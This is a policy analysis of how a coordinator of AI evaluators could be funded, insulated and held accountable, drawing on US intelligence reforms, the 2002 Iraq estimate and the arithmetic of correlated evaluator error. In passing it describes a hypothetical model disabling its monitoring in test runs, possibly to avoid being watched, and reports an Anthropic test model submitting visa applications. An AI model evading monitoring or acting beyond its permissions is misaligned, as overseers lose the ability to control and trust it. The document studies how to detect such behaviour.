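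| Halt to CAISI's reports, June 2026 | Publication | Unnamed sources; at least two reports appeared later |
| Missing censorship results, July 2026 | Priorities or publication | Absent from the published key findings; cause unknown |
| Informal reporting to the White House, by November 2026 | Possibly operational command | Two unnamed former officials |

In both cases, officials did most of the visible damage through appointments and publication. The known harm was to the people who produced the findings and to the public's chance of reading them. There is no record that anyone threatened the council's or CAISI's budget to change a finding, and no evidence that anyone falsified a result. Control of priorities may have mattered at CAISI, if somebody told it to stop testing for censorship, but there is little evidence that anyone did.

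This record doesn't prove that control of money is harmless. A dismissal makes the news, but an evaluator that softens a sentence to protect next year's grant may leave no trace. Officials who can remove a director or stop a report also don't need to threaten the budget. If a law took those powers away from a coordinator, the coordinator might start using its money to influence findings instead. An AI evaluator would therefore need protection for its funding as well, even though control of funding did little damage in these two cases.

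### Safeguards for people and reports

Publishing written instructions to evaluators would have helped in both disputes. Outsiders learned of the order to halt CAISI's reports only through unnamed sources, so they still do not know its exact terms or whether it exempted Chinese models. A charter could require anyone who instructs an evaluator about its findings, reports or staff to sign the instructions and publish them within 14 days, with secret passages removed. It could also let the evaluator ignore any instruction that remained unpublished. The publication rule would have exposed Kent's request for a rewrite much sooner. It would not cover hints made in meetings, and CAISI's informal reporting to the White House allows many chances for those.

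A deadline for releasing results would make them harder to withhold. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and published it nine days later, so a short deadline is realistic. In the imaginary case, the loss-of-control evaluator finds the six runs on day 20. The developer and the coordinator could have ten days to request redactions, and the evaluator would publish on day 30, when the model comes out. An official who wanted to keep the report secret would have to give a written reason and release an unclassified summary.

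The security exception is the weak point, because almost any result about hacking could qualify. Someone outside the coordinator, such as a judge with a security clearance, should review each use of it. Freedom of information law is too unpredictable to rely on instead. It got the Tren de Aragua memo released within about a month, but the pages it produced on the AI testing framework were almost blank.

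A fixed term might have saved Burns if the White House had needed to prove misconduct to remove him. But the inspectors general did not get their jobs back even after a court ruled that Trump had fired them unlawfully. A director employed outside the government would be easier to protect. The charter should also name an automatic successor, since a fixed term cannot stop a director from resigning. Trump told The Wall Street Journal that an acting intelligence director is "less shackled" than a permanent one, which is a good reason not to let a coordinator choose a temporary replacement.

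Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into law would help protect it from a hostile administration. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but the National Intelligence Council is already established in statute and still lost its acting chair and much of its staff. The law would also have to protect particular posts and the right to publish.

The DNI's office also has an ombudsman for complaints about political pressure on analysts. Curlee and Feinberg point out that this official answers to the same leaders who might apply the pressure. The legislature should instead appoint the AI ombudsman, who should have the right to see drafts and publish conclusions. The right to publish is essential because a department can ignore questions from members of Congress for years, as Lofgren's experience shows.

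Long grants and several funders would have done little to help Burns or Collins. CAISI already had two sources of money, but both were federal. A second publisher would have been more useful. UK AISI helped write the Kimi K3 report. The White House could not have ordered the institute to keep its part secret, although it might have put the institute's future access at risk. A coordinator could require at least two evaluators to hold the logs of every important test and give each the right to publish.

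Long grants would become more valuable once a coordinator could no longer remove directors or stop reports, but they would also protect careless evaluators. The coordinator should be able to end a grant early if outside reviewers find serious faults in the work. Somebody else should choose those reviewers, so that the coordinator can't use this power as a new threat.

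## Is a coordinator without command too weak?

Taking away a coordinator's power to dismiss directors and stop reports protects evaluators, but it also makes the coordinator easier to ignore. An evaluator could take the money and carry on with its own plans, or officials could receive every report on time and never act on one. Americans argued about this danger when they designed the DNI's office, and disputes over AI testing in 2026 revived the argument.

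### The fifth wheel

Philip Zelikow (2004) gave the best-known warning in *Assessing America's Counterterrorism Capabilities*, his testimony to the Senate as executive director of the 9/11 Commission. The commission wanted to put the new intelligence director in the White House. Zelikow said that if Congress preferred a separate agency, the director would need powers at least as strong as those the commission had proposed. Otherwise the office would become a bureaucratic "fifth wheel" and make matters worse.

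Zelikow wanted the director to receive the money that Congress votes for national intelligence, to hire and fire the heads of the agencies, and to set common rules for staff, security and computer systems. The agencies would have kept command of their own operations, and the commission saw no need for a single department of intelligence. Congress gave the director the power to set common rules, weaker control over the budget and a limited say in appointments.

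In *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004*, Zelikow (2012) recalls serving on the president's intelligence advisory board, which in late 2002 recommended creating a director of national intelligence. The board told President Bush that it would withdraw the recommendation if the director would have no authority over budgets and staff. It preferred to leave the CIA's director in charge rather than appoint a "bureaucratically impotent official".

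Curlee and Feinberg think the office has had only a modest effect. They argue that most of its directives are administrative and that many simply tell the agencies to write their own policies. They accept that its standards for analysis made the agencies' reports easier to compare, but point out that Sherman Kent had published similar principles in 1949.

Defenders of the office usually say that it exists to connect the agencies' work and was never meant to run it. Zelikow's favourite example of what that could involve is from January 2000, when American intelligence tracked several future 9/11 hijackers to Kuala Lumpur and then lost them. He compares the agencies to specialists treating a patient without an attending physician to coordinate them. A proper plan would have given tasks to several CIA stations, the NSA, the FBI, the State Department and immigration officers at ports of entry.

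He wanted a National Counterterrorism Center to write such plans and each agency to carry out its part under its own chain of command. If a department head objected, the centre would have to give way or take the dispute to the National Security Council and the president.

Congress weakened this planning role as well, but Zelikow still concluded in 2012 that the centre had been an important innovation and that the reforms had brought foreign and domestic intelligence closer together. He was less sure about money and duplication, where he thought the DNI had achieved something, but less than reformers had hoped. He had reason to be proud of the reforms, which he had helped to design, but also to be disappointed, because Congress had removed parts he cared about.

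### Blair and the CIA station chiefs

Dennis Blair, the third DNI, came into office in 2009 intending to use all his powers. In most countries the CIA's station chief, who runs the agency's local office, also represented American intelligence as a whole. On May 19 Blair issued a memo claiming the right to choose someone from another agency for that second role. His reason was that a senior NSA officer might be the better representative in countries where, according to CBS News, the United States has few spies and relies mostly on intercepted communications.

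Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, responded the next day with a cable that, according to HeraldNet's *Dueling spy chiefs*, in effect told station chiefs to ignore Blair until the National Security Council had settled the matter. The dispute reached James Jones, President Obama's national security adviser. Vice President Joe Biden also stepped in, and in November the White House sided with the CIA.

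Jones put the decision in a memo saying that the CIA would always hold these posts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House brokers intelligence dispute* (2009). Blair had also sought a place in the chain of command for covert action, such as drone strikes in Pakistan, but Panetta wanted to keep the CIA's direct line to the White House. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA spy missions will be reviewed* reports that after the White House rejected this request too, Blair claimed a right to review CIA missions. His own directive on overseas representatives later had to change. The new version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the job to the CIA station chief "in all cases", though it also deals with chiefs whom the DNI considers ineffective.

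Blair had a signed directive, but Panetta had the stations, the foreign contacts and the support of the White House. Curlee and Feinberg call the fight an unforced error, because Panetta was close to the president and the vice president. They add that Blair's predecessors had wanted the same power but expected to lose. The CIA had defeated a similar attempt by Mike McConnell's office the year before. Once Blair had lost in public, other agencies had less reason to fear the DNI.

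The dispute is good evidence that a coordinator can't take over an agency's relationships by memo. It is weaker evidence on whether a DNI can set priorities or write a budget, because Blair was trying to move closer to operations. An AI coordinator would provoke the same dispute if it tried to replace METR's or CAISI's contacts at a developer with its own staff.

### Refusing to certify a budget

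The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy has a formal way to challenge agencies that it doesn't command. Congress created the office in 1988 to coordinate work on drugs across the government, from police and border agencies to the military and health services. Under section 1703 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the office reviews their drug budgets in several steps:

1. Each agency sends its request to the office's director at the same time as to its own superiors, before OMB sees it.
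2. The director compares the request with the national drug strategy. If it is inadequate, the director replies with the sums and programmes that would make it adequate.
3. The agency must include these in its submission to OMB, along with a statement of how they would affect its other work.
4. The director checks the submission. If the changes are missing, the director may refuse to certify the budget and must then inform Congress.

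A refusal adds no money, because the president still decides what to request and Congress decides what to spend. Directors have rarely refused, because doing so starts a public quarrel inside the president's own administration. The threat of refusal may still help them in private negotiations, though disputes settled that way are hard to count.

The best-known refusal came in November 1997, when Barry McCaffrey, the retired general who headed the office, declined to certify the Defense Department's drug budget of about $809 million for fiscal 1999. He wanted another $141 million, mainly for operations in the Andes, Mexico and the Caribbean and for the National Guard. The Pentagon would have had to take the money from other military needs.

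The two sides compromised. The request that went to Congress in early 1998 was about $73 million (9 percent) higher than the one McCaffrey had rejected. That was roughly half the increase he wanted. Later that year Congress renewed the office and set out the certification procedure in more detail.

McCaffrey did better against the Pentagon than Blair did against the CIA. McCaffrey asked for a limited sum and left the military in charge of its operations. The law gave him a procedure that the defense secretary could not simply ignore, and he also had a cabinet seat and a military reputation. A less prominent director might have got less, and one successful refusal doesn't show that a second would work.

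This power would be useful to an AI coordinator because it applies to money the coordinator does not hold. The hypothetical coordinator could decide how to spend its own $100 million and also tell Congress that, for example, CAISI's $10 million was too little for the tests the government expected. It would need to object sparingly, because if it rejected every budget every year, Congress would start to ignore its objections.

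### Who leads American AI testing

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave most of the work on AI hacking abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the main tasks as follows:

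| Task | In charge | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified process for testing hacking abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, Commerce |
| Decide which models the process covers | NSA's director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, other Pentagon officials |
| Design the voluntary scheme for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, Commerce |
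| Set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |

The order does not mention CAISI. Commerce takes part only in a consultative role, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had left out the Commerce Secretary. The draft would also have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30, while some industry officials wanted 14.

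These tasks came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse, and that the order leaves the roles and resources for building the tests unclear. Three days later, a presidential memorandum told the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on AI security, which could include more joint testing.

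Commerce had an earlier claim to the lead. In May CAISI announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. CAISI's agreements with developers already allowed for classified tests. The June order does not specify which dealings a developer with such an agreement should have with CAISI and which with the new group. Within days of the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. So he could restrain Commerce's evaluator even though the order had not put him in charge of testing.

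Cairncross did not clearly lead the policy either. E&E News' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* reports that he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed about their roles, and that Bessent thought the response to Anthropic's Mythos model was too slow. By mid-June Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Yet The Wall Street Journal described the order as a win for both men, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Much of this comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted to help one side.

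Congress created Cairncross's post in 2021 to prevent this kind of confusion. Frazier (2026) explains in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that the post didn't prevent it because the office's influence depends on the president's confidence. The office has about 85 staff and many responsibilities but few powers of its own. In May, Trump postponed signing the order hours before the ceremony, reportedly at the urging of his former AI adviser David Sacks. Neither Cairncross nor Bessent knew in advance.

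Frazier suggests modeling the National Cyber Director on the US trade representative, to whom Congress gave "primary responsibility" for trade policy in the 1970s. That wording would help settle who leads. But the trade representative also negotiates for the country, so a department that wants something in a trade deal has to work with that office. The National Cyber Director has no comparable leverage over other departments. Frazier's other proposal, authority over federal cybersecurity spending, would probably help more.

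A smaller change might have eased the conflict between Commerce and the new group. In June, Senator Budd's office asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA's. The NSA could handle tests that need secret knowledge while CAISI dealt with developers and shared methods. Someone would still have to settle disagreements about who runs which tests.

### Tests that officials barely used

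A different problem with the government's decisions about particular models that summer was that CAISI had only a peripheral part in them, according to Transformer, which favours a stronger CAISI. The decisions were to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay, then approve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, reportedly received a briefing on what the Anthropic model could do, but his staff's own tests seem to have had little influence.

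The Commerce Department formally imposed the controls, so CAISI and the officials who signed them had the same boss, Lutnick. This did not help much, because Lutnick seems to have had less influence than Bessent, Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Putting Cairncross in command of every government tester might have prevented some duplicated work, but Bessent and Wiles would still have had influence with the president.

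Tests can show how well a model attacks a network, but they could not have settled the whole question, because officials must also consider the harm to foreign customers, American companies and relations with allies. Officials may have read CAISI's results and reasonably decided that other considerations mattered more. Outsiders can't tell, because officials did not have to explain how they used the results. As Transformer points out, no one in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

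UK AISI has no power to command officials either, but Transformer credits it with more influence across government, partly through its work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its ties to the prime minister. Those ties could weaken if the prime minister or an adviser changed, whereas a legal duty would remain until Parliament repealed it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced another coordinator, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and Wiles.

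The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This began a 120-day period, which ends on February 12, 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the working groups include

- one on the White House Accord, which Clayton and Cairncross run;
- one under Michael, which is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

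The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate being told late about incidents, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

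Public accounts of the charter mention no budget and no authority over evaluators. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump did not describe the task force's powers when he announced it. Its leaders have powers through their main jobs. Clayton helps set the NSA's priorities and budget, and Ferguson's agency can investigate companies that make deceptive claims. Kupor's office oversees federal hiring, which matters to CAISI because it is short of staff. None of the four controls the money that Commerce gives CAISI.

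The task force has made some progress with developers. The companies in the accord accepted a deadline for hiring outside auditors. They may have agreed because the president was watching, because they wanted to avoid a law, or because they had already promised to in September. The agreement doesn't show that the task force could get CAISI and the NSA to divide up their tests.

The task force may soon need a way to choose among evaluators. According to MeriTalk, Kupor told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check. Those officials would need evaluators to help them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the task force for lacking authorisation from Congress. Without it, a later president could close the task force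 as quickly as Trump created it.

### Where coordinators got their influence

| Coordinator | Relevant control of funds | President's backing | Others' legal duty to respond | Something others needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNI in the 2009 station dispute | Little; the budget wasn't at stake | No | Weak | No | Lost |
| Drug policy office, 1997 | No | Some | Yes | No | Got about half the extra money |
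| National Cyber Director, mid-2026 | No | Uncertain | Weak | No | Shared the lead with the Treasury |
| CAISI, mid-2026 | No | No | No | Technical skill and agreements with developers | Tested models but had little influence |
| Super Intelligence Force, late 2026 | None known | Yes | None known | Its leaders' other powers | Helped obtain dates for company audits |

A president's backing can bring quick results. Zelikow thought McConnell was probably the most effective of the first four DNIs and gave some of the credit to an interested and supportive White House. Yet McConnell's office lost a dispute with the CIA over overseas representatives. A president may support a coordinator's general role without taking the coordinator's side in every dispute, and that support usually lasts only while the president is paying attention.

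Control of funds is more durable when it covers the right funds. The DNI did not control the FBI's total budget, so the money for the DNI's priority there came out of the bureau's law enforcement funds. The drug policy office had less formal control over the Pentagon's money in 1997 but still got a real increase, because the Pentagon had to deal with the office's objection before the budget became final.

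Coordinators can also earn cooperation by providing something useful. Zelikow's model was MI5, Britain's domestic security service. It is fairly small and gets much of its strength from pooling expertise and coordinating the work of police forces and MI6. Police have a reason to work with MI5 even when it can't give them orders, because it knows things about their suspects that they don't.

CAISI had skilled staff and access to models, which other agencies might have needed, but senior officials could decide what to do with a model without using either. So a coordinator's services give it influence only over people who can't easily manage without them.

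These cases are few and differ in many ways, so the table can't show how much each condition contributed. No coordinator in it had all four. But McCaffrey's partial success suggests that a legal duty to respond can partly make up for a lack of money or command. For AI evaluation, such a duty would also be safer than relying on the president, whose support could quickly shift from the coordinator to an embarrassed developer.

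### Getting evaluators to cooperate and officials to answer

The imaginary coordinator would have enough money to influence its three evaluators, because it gives each of them $30 million a year. Suppose the escape test that the cyber and loss-of-control evaluators had both planned would cost each of them $2 million. The coordinator could pay the loss-of-control evaluator $2 million from its reserve to run the test and pay the cyber evaluator $500,000 to check the transcripts, for a total of $2.5 million instead of $4 million. The cyber evaluator could still run its own version with other money, and that second test might reveal a mistake.

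This approach offers extra money for joint work without threatening the annual grants. A threat that makes an evaluator cooperate could also make it soften a finding. A coordinator could even have too much influence if evaluators could get models and computing power only through it. It should therefore publish rules for sharing both, so that an evaluator can't lose its access for writing a harsh report.

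If the evaluators disagree about a joint plan, the coordinator could drop it or take it to someone with authority over all of them, as in Zelikow's proposal for the counterterrorism centre. Taking it to a superior could work for the NSA and CAISI, which both answer to the US president. If the evaluators have no common superior, the coordinator would have to persuade them or pay someone else to do the work.

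None of this would make officials act on a result. Even if the coordinator arranged the loss-of-control test perfectly, the developer could still release the model on day 30, ten days after the evaluator found the six runs, without any official having decided whether the runs mattered. Giving the coordinator command of all three evaluators would not change that.

American transport safety law has a useful rule for bodies that can recommend but not command. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines or railways. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. The department can still refuse, and some recommendations go unfulfilled for years, but Congress and the public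 know who refused and why.

For AI, the deadline would have to be much shorter. A law could name one official who must answer any serious finding within five days, by day 25 in the example. The official could restrict the release if another law allowed it, ask for more tests or accept the risk. The official would send the reply to the coordinator, the evaluator and the legislature, with secret details in an annex. Five days is too short to judge a complicated result carefully, so the official should be able to give a provisional answer and correct it later.

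The law would also have to define a serious finding. If officials had to reply to every failed test, they would soon sign standard letters without reading the reports. Evaluators and officials could agree on thresholds before a test begins, such as a model disabling its monitoring in more than 1 percent of at least 200 runs. The developer should also have to respond to a serious finding before releasing the model, because in most countries developers, not officials, decide whether to release a model.

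## Does common direction make evaluators fail together?

A coordinator that gets evaluators to share methods, software and staff will also make them more alike. Results from a common method are easier to compare, and nobody has to pay to build the same test twice. But evaluators who all work the same way can all miss the same danger, and their agreement will then look like confirmation.

### The arithmetic of shared error

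Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, three evaluators look for it, and each misses such flaws 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one evaluator's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose the three evaluators share a method. In 10 percent of cases, a fault in the method makes all three miss, and in the rest each misses independently with probability one ninth. Each evaluator still misses 20 percent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9), so its own record looks no worse. But all three now miss together about 10.1 percent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³), nearly 13 times the 0.8 percent expected if their misses were fully independent.

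| Evaluators | All miss, independent errors | All miss, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The shared fault also makes several clean reports weaker evidence that a model lacks the flaw. Suppose one model in ten has the flaw and evaluators never raise false alarms. One clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent. Three clean reports from independent evaluators lower it below 0.1 percent, but three from evaluators with the shared fault lower it only to 1.1 percent.

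A common method can still be the better choice. If evaluators working alone would each miss half of all flaws, all three would miss the same flaw 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.1 percent under the common method. The two arrangements perform equally well when each evaluator's own method misses about 47 percent of flaws. A common method therefore makes most sense for a new risk that few people know how to test, and less sense once several evaluators have good methods of their own.

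### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

American intelligence agencies made a serious shared error before the invasion of Iraq. In September 2002 several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by all the agencies, on Iraq's weapons. Such estimates typically take three to six months. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the agencies received a draft of this one on September 23, met for a day on September 25 and approved the final text on October 1. The drafters skipped the usual review by outside experts, who a senior official later said would only have been an "amen chorus".

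The agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and was developing drones probably intended for biological attacks. After the invasion, investigators found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991.

The nuclear judgment depended heavily on thousands of aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the agency for satellite imagery thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for artillery rockets. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the wider judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department agreed with the majority because of other evidence, including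 reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa.

An agency that could not persuade the others was free to write its own dissent. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) gave the three dissents very different amounts of space:

| Dissenter | Disputed claim | Place in the key judgments | What inquiries concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the tubes were part of it | Two paragraphs at the end, with a pointer from the opening paragraph | No programme after 1991; the tubes were probably for rockets |
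| Energy Department | The tubes were part of a nuclear programme | One sentence in parentheses | The tubes were probably for rockets |
| Air Force intelligence | Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons | Two sentences in a list | The Air Force's view fitted the evidence better |

The State Department's bureau also called the African uranium claims "highly dubious", but that remark appeared in an annex on page 84, while the claims were on page 24. The key judgments contain no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Readers therefore had some warning about the nuclear programme and the drones, but none about the chemical and biological weapons, where every agency had made the same mistake.

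The public had even less warning. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the secret estimate with the version the CIA released a week before Congress was to vote on the war. The public version left out the three agencies' dissents and the table of confidence levels, and used phrases such as "most analysts believe". It also dropped "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings, which presented opinions as facts. Some other cuts, however, made the public version less alarming.

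### How the agencies came to agree

The WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the failure, traced one of the errors from agency to agency in its *Case Study*. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, said the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, but they had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in a rocket Iraq already used. The Energy Department had published those dimensions in August 2001, but the centre's two main rocket analysts said they did not know them. CIA analysts took the centre's opinion as support and became more confident in their own. When a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

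The two correct dissents on the tubes were not fully independent either, because the State Department's bureau relied on the Energy Department's technical experts. On both sides, one group's knowledge or ignorance of rockets and centrifuges shaped more than one assessment.

Both inquiries mainly blamed poor analysis and thin intelligence, and neither found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The WMD Commission found that a reasonable suspicion, based on Iraq's past deceptions, had become a presumption. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to be fooled again, so they treated missing evidence as proof that Iraq had hidden it well. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this "group think" and criticised managers for not using the "red teams" and devil's advocates that existed to challenge such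 assumptions. It also described "layering", in which analysts built one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. For example, the estimate of up to 500 tons of chemical agents rested largely on suspected shipments of chemical weapons, which analysts had inferred from sightings of a particular kind of tanker truck.

Common priorities contributed to the intelligence failure on Iraq's weapons in one respect. Officers who recruited human sources had guidance to look for the locations and extent of the weapons, but none to find out whether Iraq had any. An AI coordinator could make a similar mistake by asking every evaluator how well a model's safeguards stop cyberattacks, without asking anyone whether the model might start one by itself.

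However, the estimate is weak evidence that a common coordinator causes common errors. Foreign intelligence services, which no American official directed, also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. The agencies shared a history, an assumption and some bad sources that would have misled them under almost any arrangement. Their separation did help the dissenters, who had their own experts and worked for different departments, so the CIA could not make them sign even when it outvoted them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had inspectors in Iraq from late 2002, also concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

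### Standard wording and separate conclusions

The estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to require regular reviews of how well the agencies' reports expressed uncertainty. The DNI's office responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current, fuller version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), standardises how analysts reason and write, but not what they conclude.

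The directive assigns fixed ranges to probability words. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst might judge an event 60 percent likely from excellent sources or from a single rumour. To keep probability and confidence distinct, the directive bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

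Other rules address faults that the Iraq inquiries found. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions, explain what would change if an important assumption proved wrong, and assess plausible alternatives. They should also tell readers about significant differences between agencies. Each agency reviews its own reports against these standards, and the DNI's office runs a wider review and reports its findings to Congress.

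There is little evidence on how well this works. A research brief from the National Intelligence University found that the agencies had struggled with the directive because it never defined its confidence levels, which they then used inconsistently. Curlee and Feinberg acknowledge greater comparability, but that does not show that analysts now make fewer mistakes, because a team can express a false assumption in standard language.

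The duty to report differences would still be valuable for AI. Suppose the cyber and biological evaluators think the model in the earlier example switched off its monitoring because of a software fault, while the loss-of-control evaluator thinks it was trying to avoid being watched. Writing in a joint summary that "most evaluators" suspect a software fault would hide the opinion of the one evaluator that specialises in loss of control. The coordinator should let each dissenter write its own text, print it beside the disputed finding and keep it in the public version. Officials could remove secret details, but not the fact that an evaluator disagreed.

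### What AI evaluators already share

The international network of public evaluators has adopted standards similar in spirit to Directive 203. After its members met in San Diego in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published eight practices on which they agreed. Evaluators should

- state the purpose of a test before they develop it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
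- decide whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and adjust prompts and settings to match;
- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

None of these practices requires two members to run the same test or to agree on what counts as dangerous. They could even expose shared errors, because outsiders can find faults more easily when a test's methods are public.

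Shared tasks and software carry more risk. For example, every institute that ran the July 2025 hacking task with the missing file would have had the same fault in its test. If evaluators all used the same limit on computing power, they could also all underestimate the same model.

The network left open whether to base tests on "risk models", which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. A risk model helps an evaluator avoid measuring skills that don't matter, but if every member used the same one, they would all neglect the harms it left out. The members would do better to require each evaluator to state its risk model than to choose one for everybody.

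Because evaluators and developers draw on the same small pool of specialists, evaluators may also share an outlook that no standard mentions, finding the same risks interesting and the same tests natural. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "industry and ideological capture", because evaluators depend on the goodwill of a few companies while the bodies that could set standards for evaluators are still new. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. That would let them see much more, but Kalkar and colleagues fear it will also make evaluators think of their work as a service to developers.

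A common background could plausibly make evaluators miss the same flaw, but it is hard to measure how often this happens because someone else must first find the flaw. Outside evaluators used to neglect developers' internal containment. They may have shared a blind spot, or the developers may not have let them look. Similar training also helps specialists spot technical mistakes in one another's work.

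If lawmakers decided which AI systems need independent checks, as in the pooled fund, the evaluators' outlook would have less influence, but a single list of risks could replace several imperfect ones. Hiring fraud investigators or hospital safety inspectors as testers would add new concerns and leave everyone free to pursue the old ones.

### The case for duplication

In 1969 Martin Landau published the classic defence of duplication in government, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau thought that overlapping offices, which reformers tended to regard as waste, could make a government more reliable in the same way.

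Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he argued that officials should try several competing strategies at once and keep them separate. Every plan is an experiment, and nobody can tell whether it is the best one without something to compare it with. He added that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. The blog applies this to the F-35, for which the Pentagon had no rival aircraft as a comparison.

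The argument for redundancy depends on the spare parts being independent. According to Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, defenders of duplicated programmes borrow this argument from engineers, who can make an aircraft far safer by adding engines that fail for separate reasons. Critics reply that duplication wastes money and that coordinating the duplicates costs even more. Doran also attributes much of the duplication in American government to congressional committees protecting their jurisdictions, so an overlap is not necessarily a deliberate safeguard.

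People can also behave differently when they know they have a backup. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, pointed out that earlier work on duplication had ignored how agencies respond to one another. The political scientist Scott Sagan suggested that extra guards at nuclear sites could reduce security if they shared a weakness, left the work to each other or encouraged managers to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit.

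For AI, the most practical objection is that duplicate tests use up scarce access and time. In the earlier figures, a first test for a flaw catches it 80 percent of the time, and an independent second test raises that to 96 percent, a gain of 16 points. If a developer allows only one more test before release, a test for a different, unexamined flaw is therefore worth five times as much as a second test for the same flaw, provided the two flaws are equally likely and equally harmful. If the second evaluator shares the first one's faulty method, the second test adds only 8.9 points, and testing for the different flaw is worth nine times as much.

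A coordinator should usually have every serious risk evaluated once before repeating any evaluation, and should repeat evaluations only for risks that are much worse than the rest. It should choose the second evaluator for its different methods. A second evaluator that misses 40 percent of flaws, independently of the first, would reduce the share that both miss to 8 percent, while a more skilled one that shares the first's fault would leave 11.1 percent undetected.

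### Splitting the budget

The imaginary coordinator could divide its $90 million in annual grants as follows, using the earlier price of $1.5 million for a full test:

| Kind of test | Who chooses it | Annual sum | Full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | The coordinator | $54 million | 36 |
| Duplicate | The coordinator, from tests that another evaluator has run | $18 million | 12 |
| Self-chosen | Each evaluator | $18 million | 12 |

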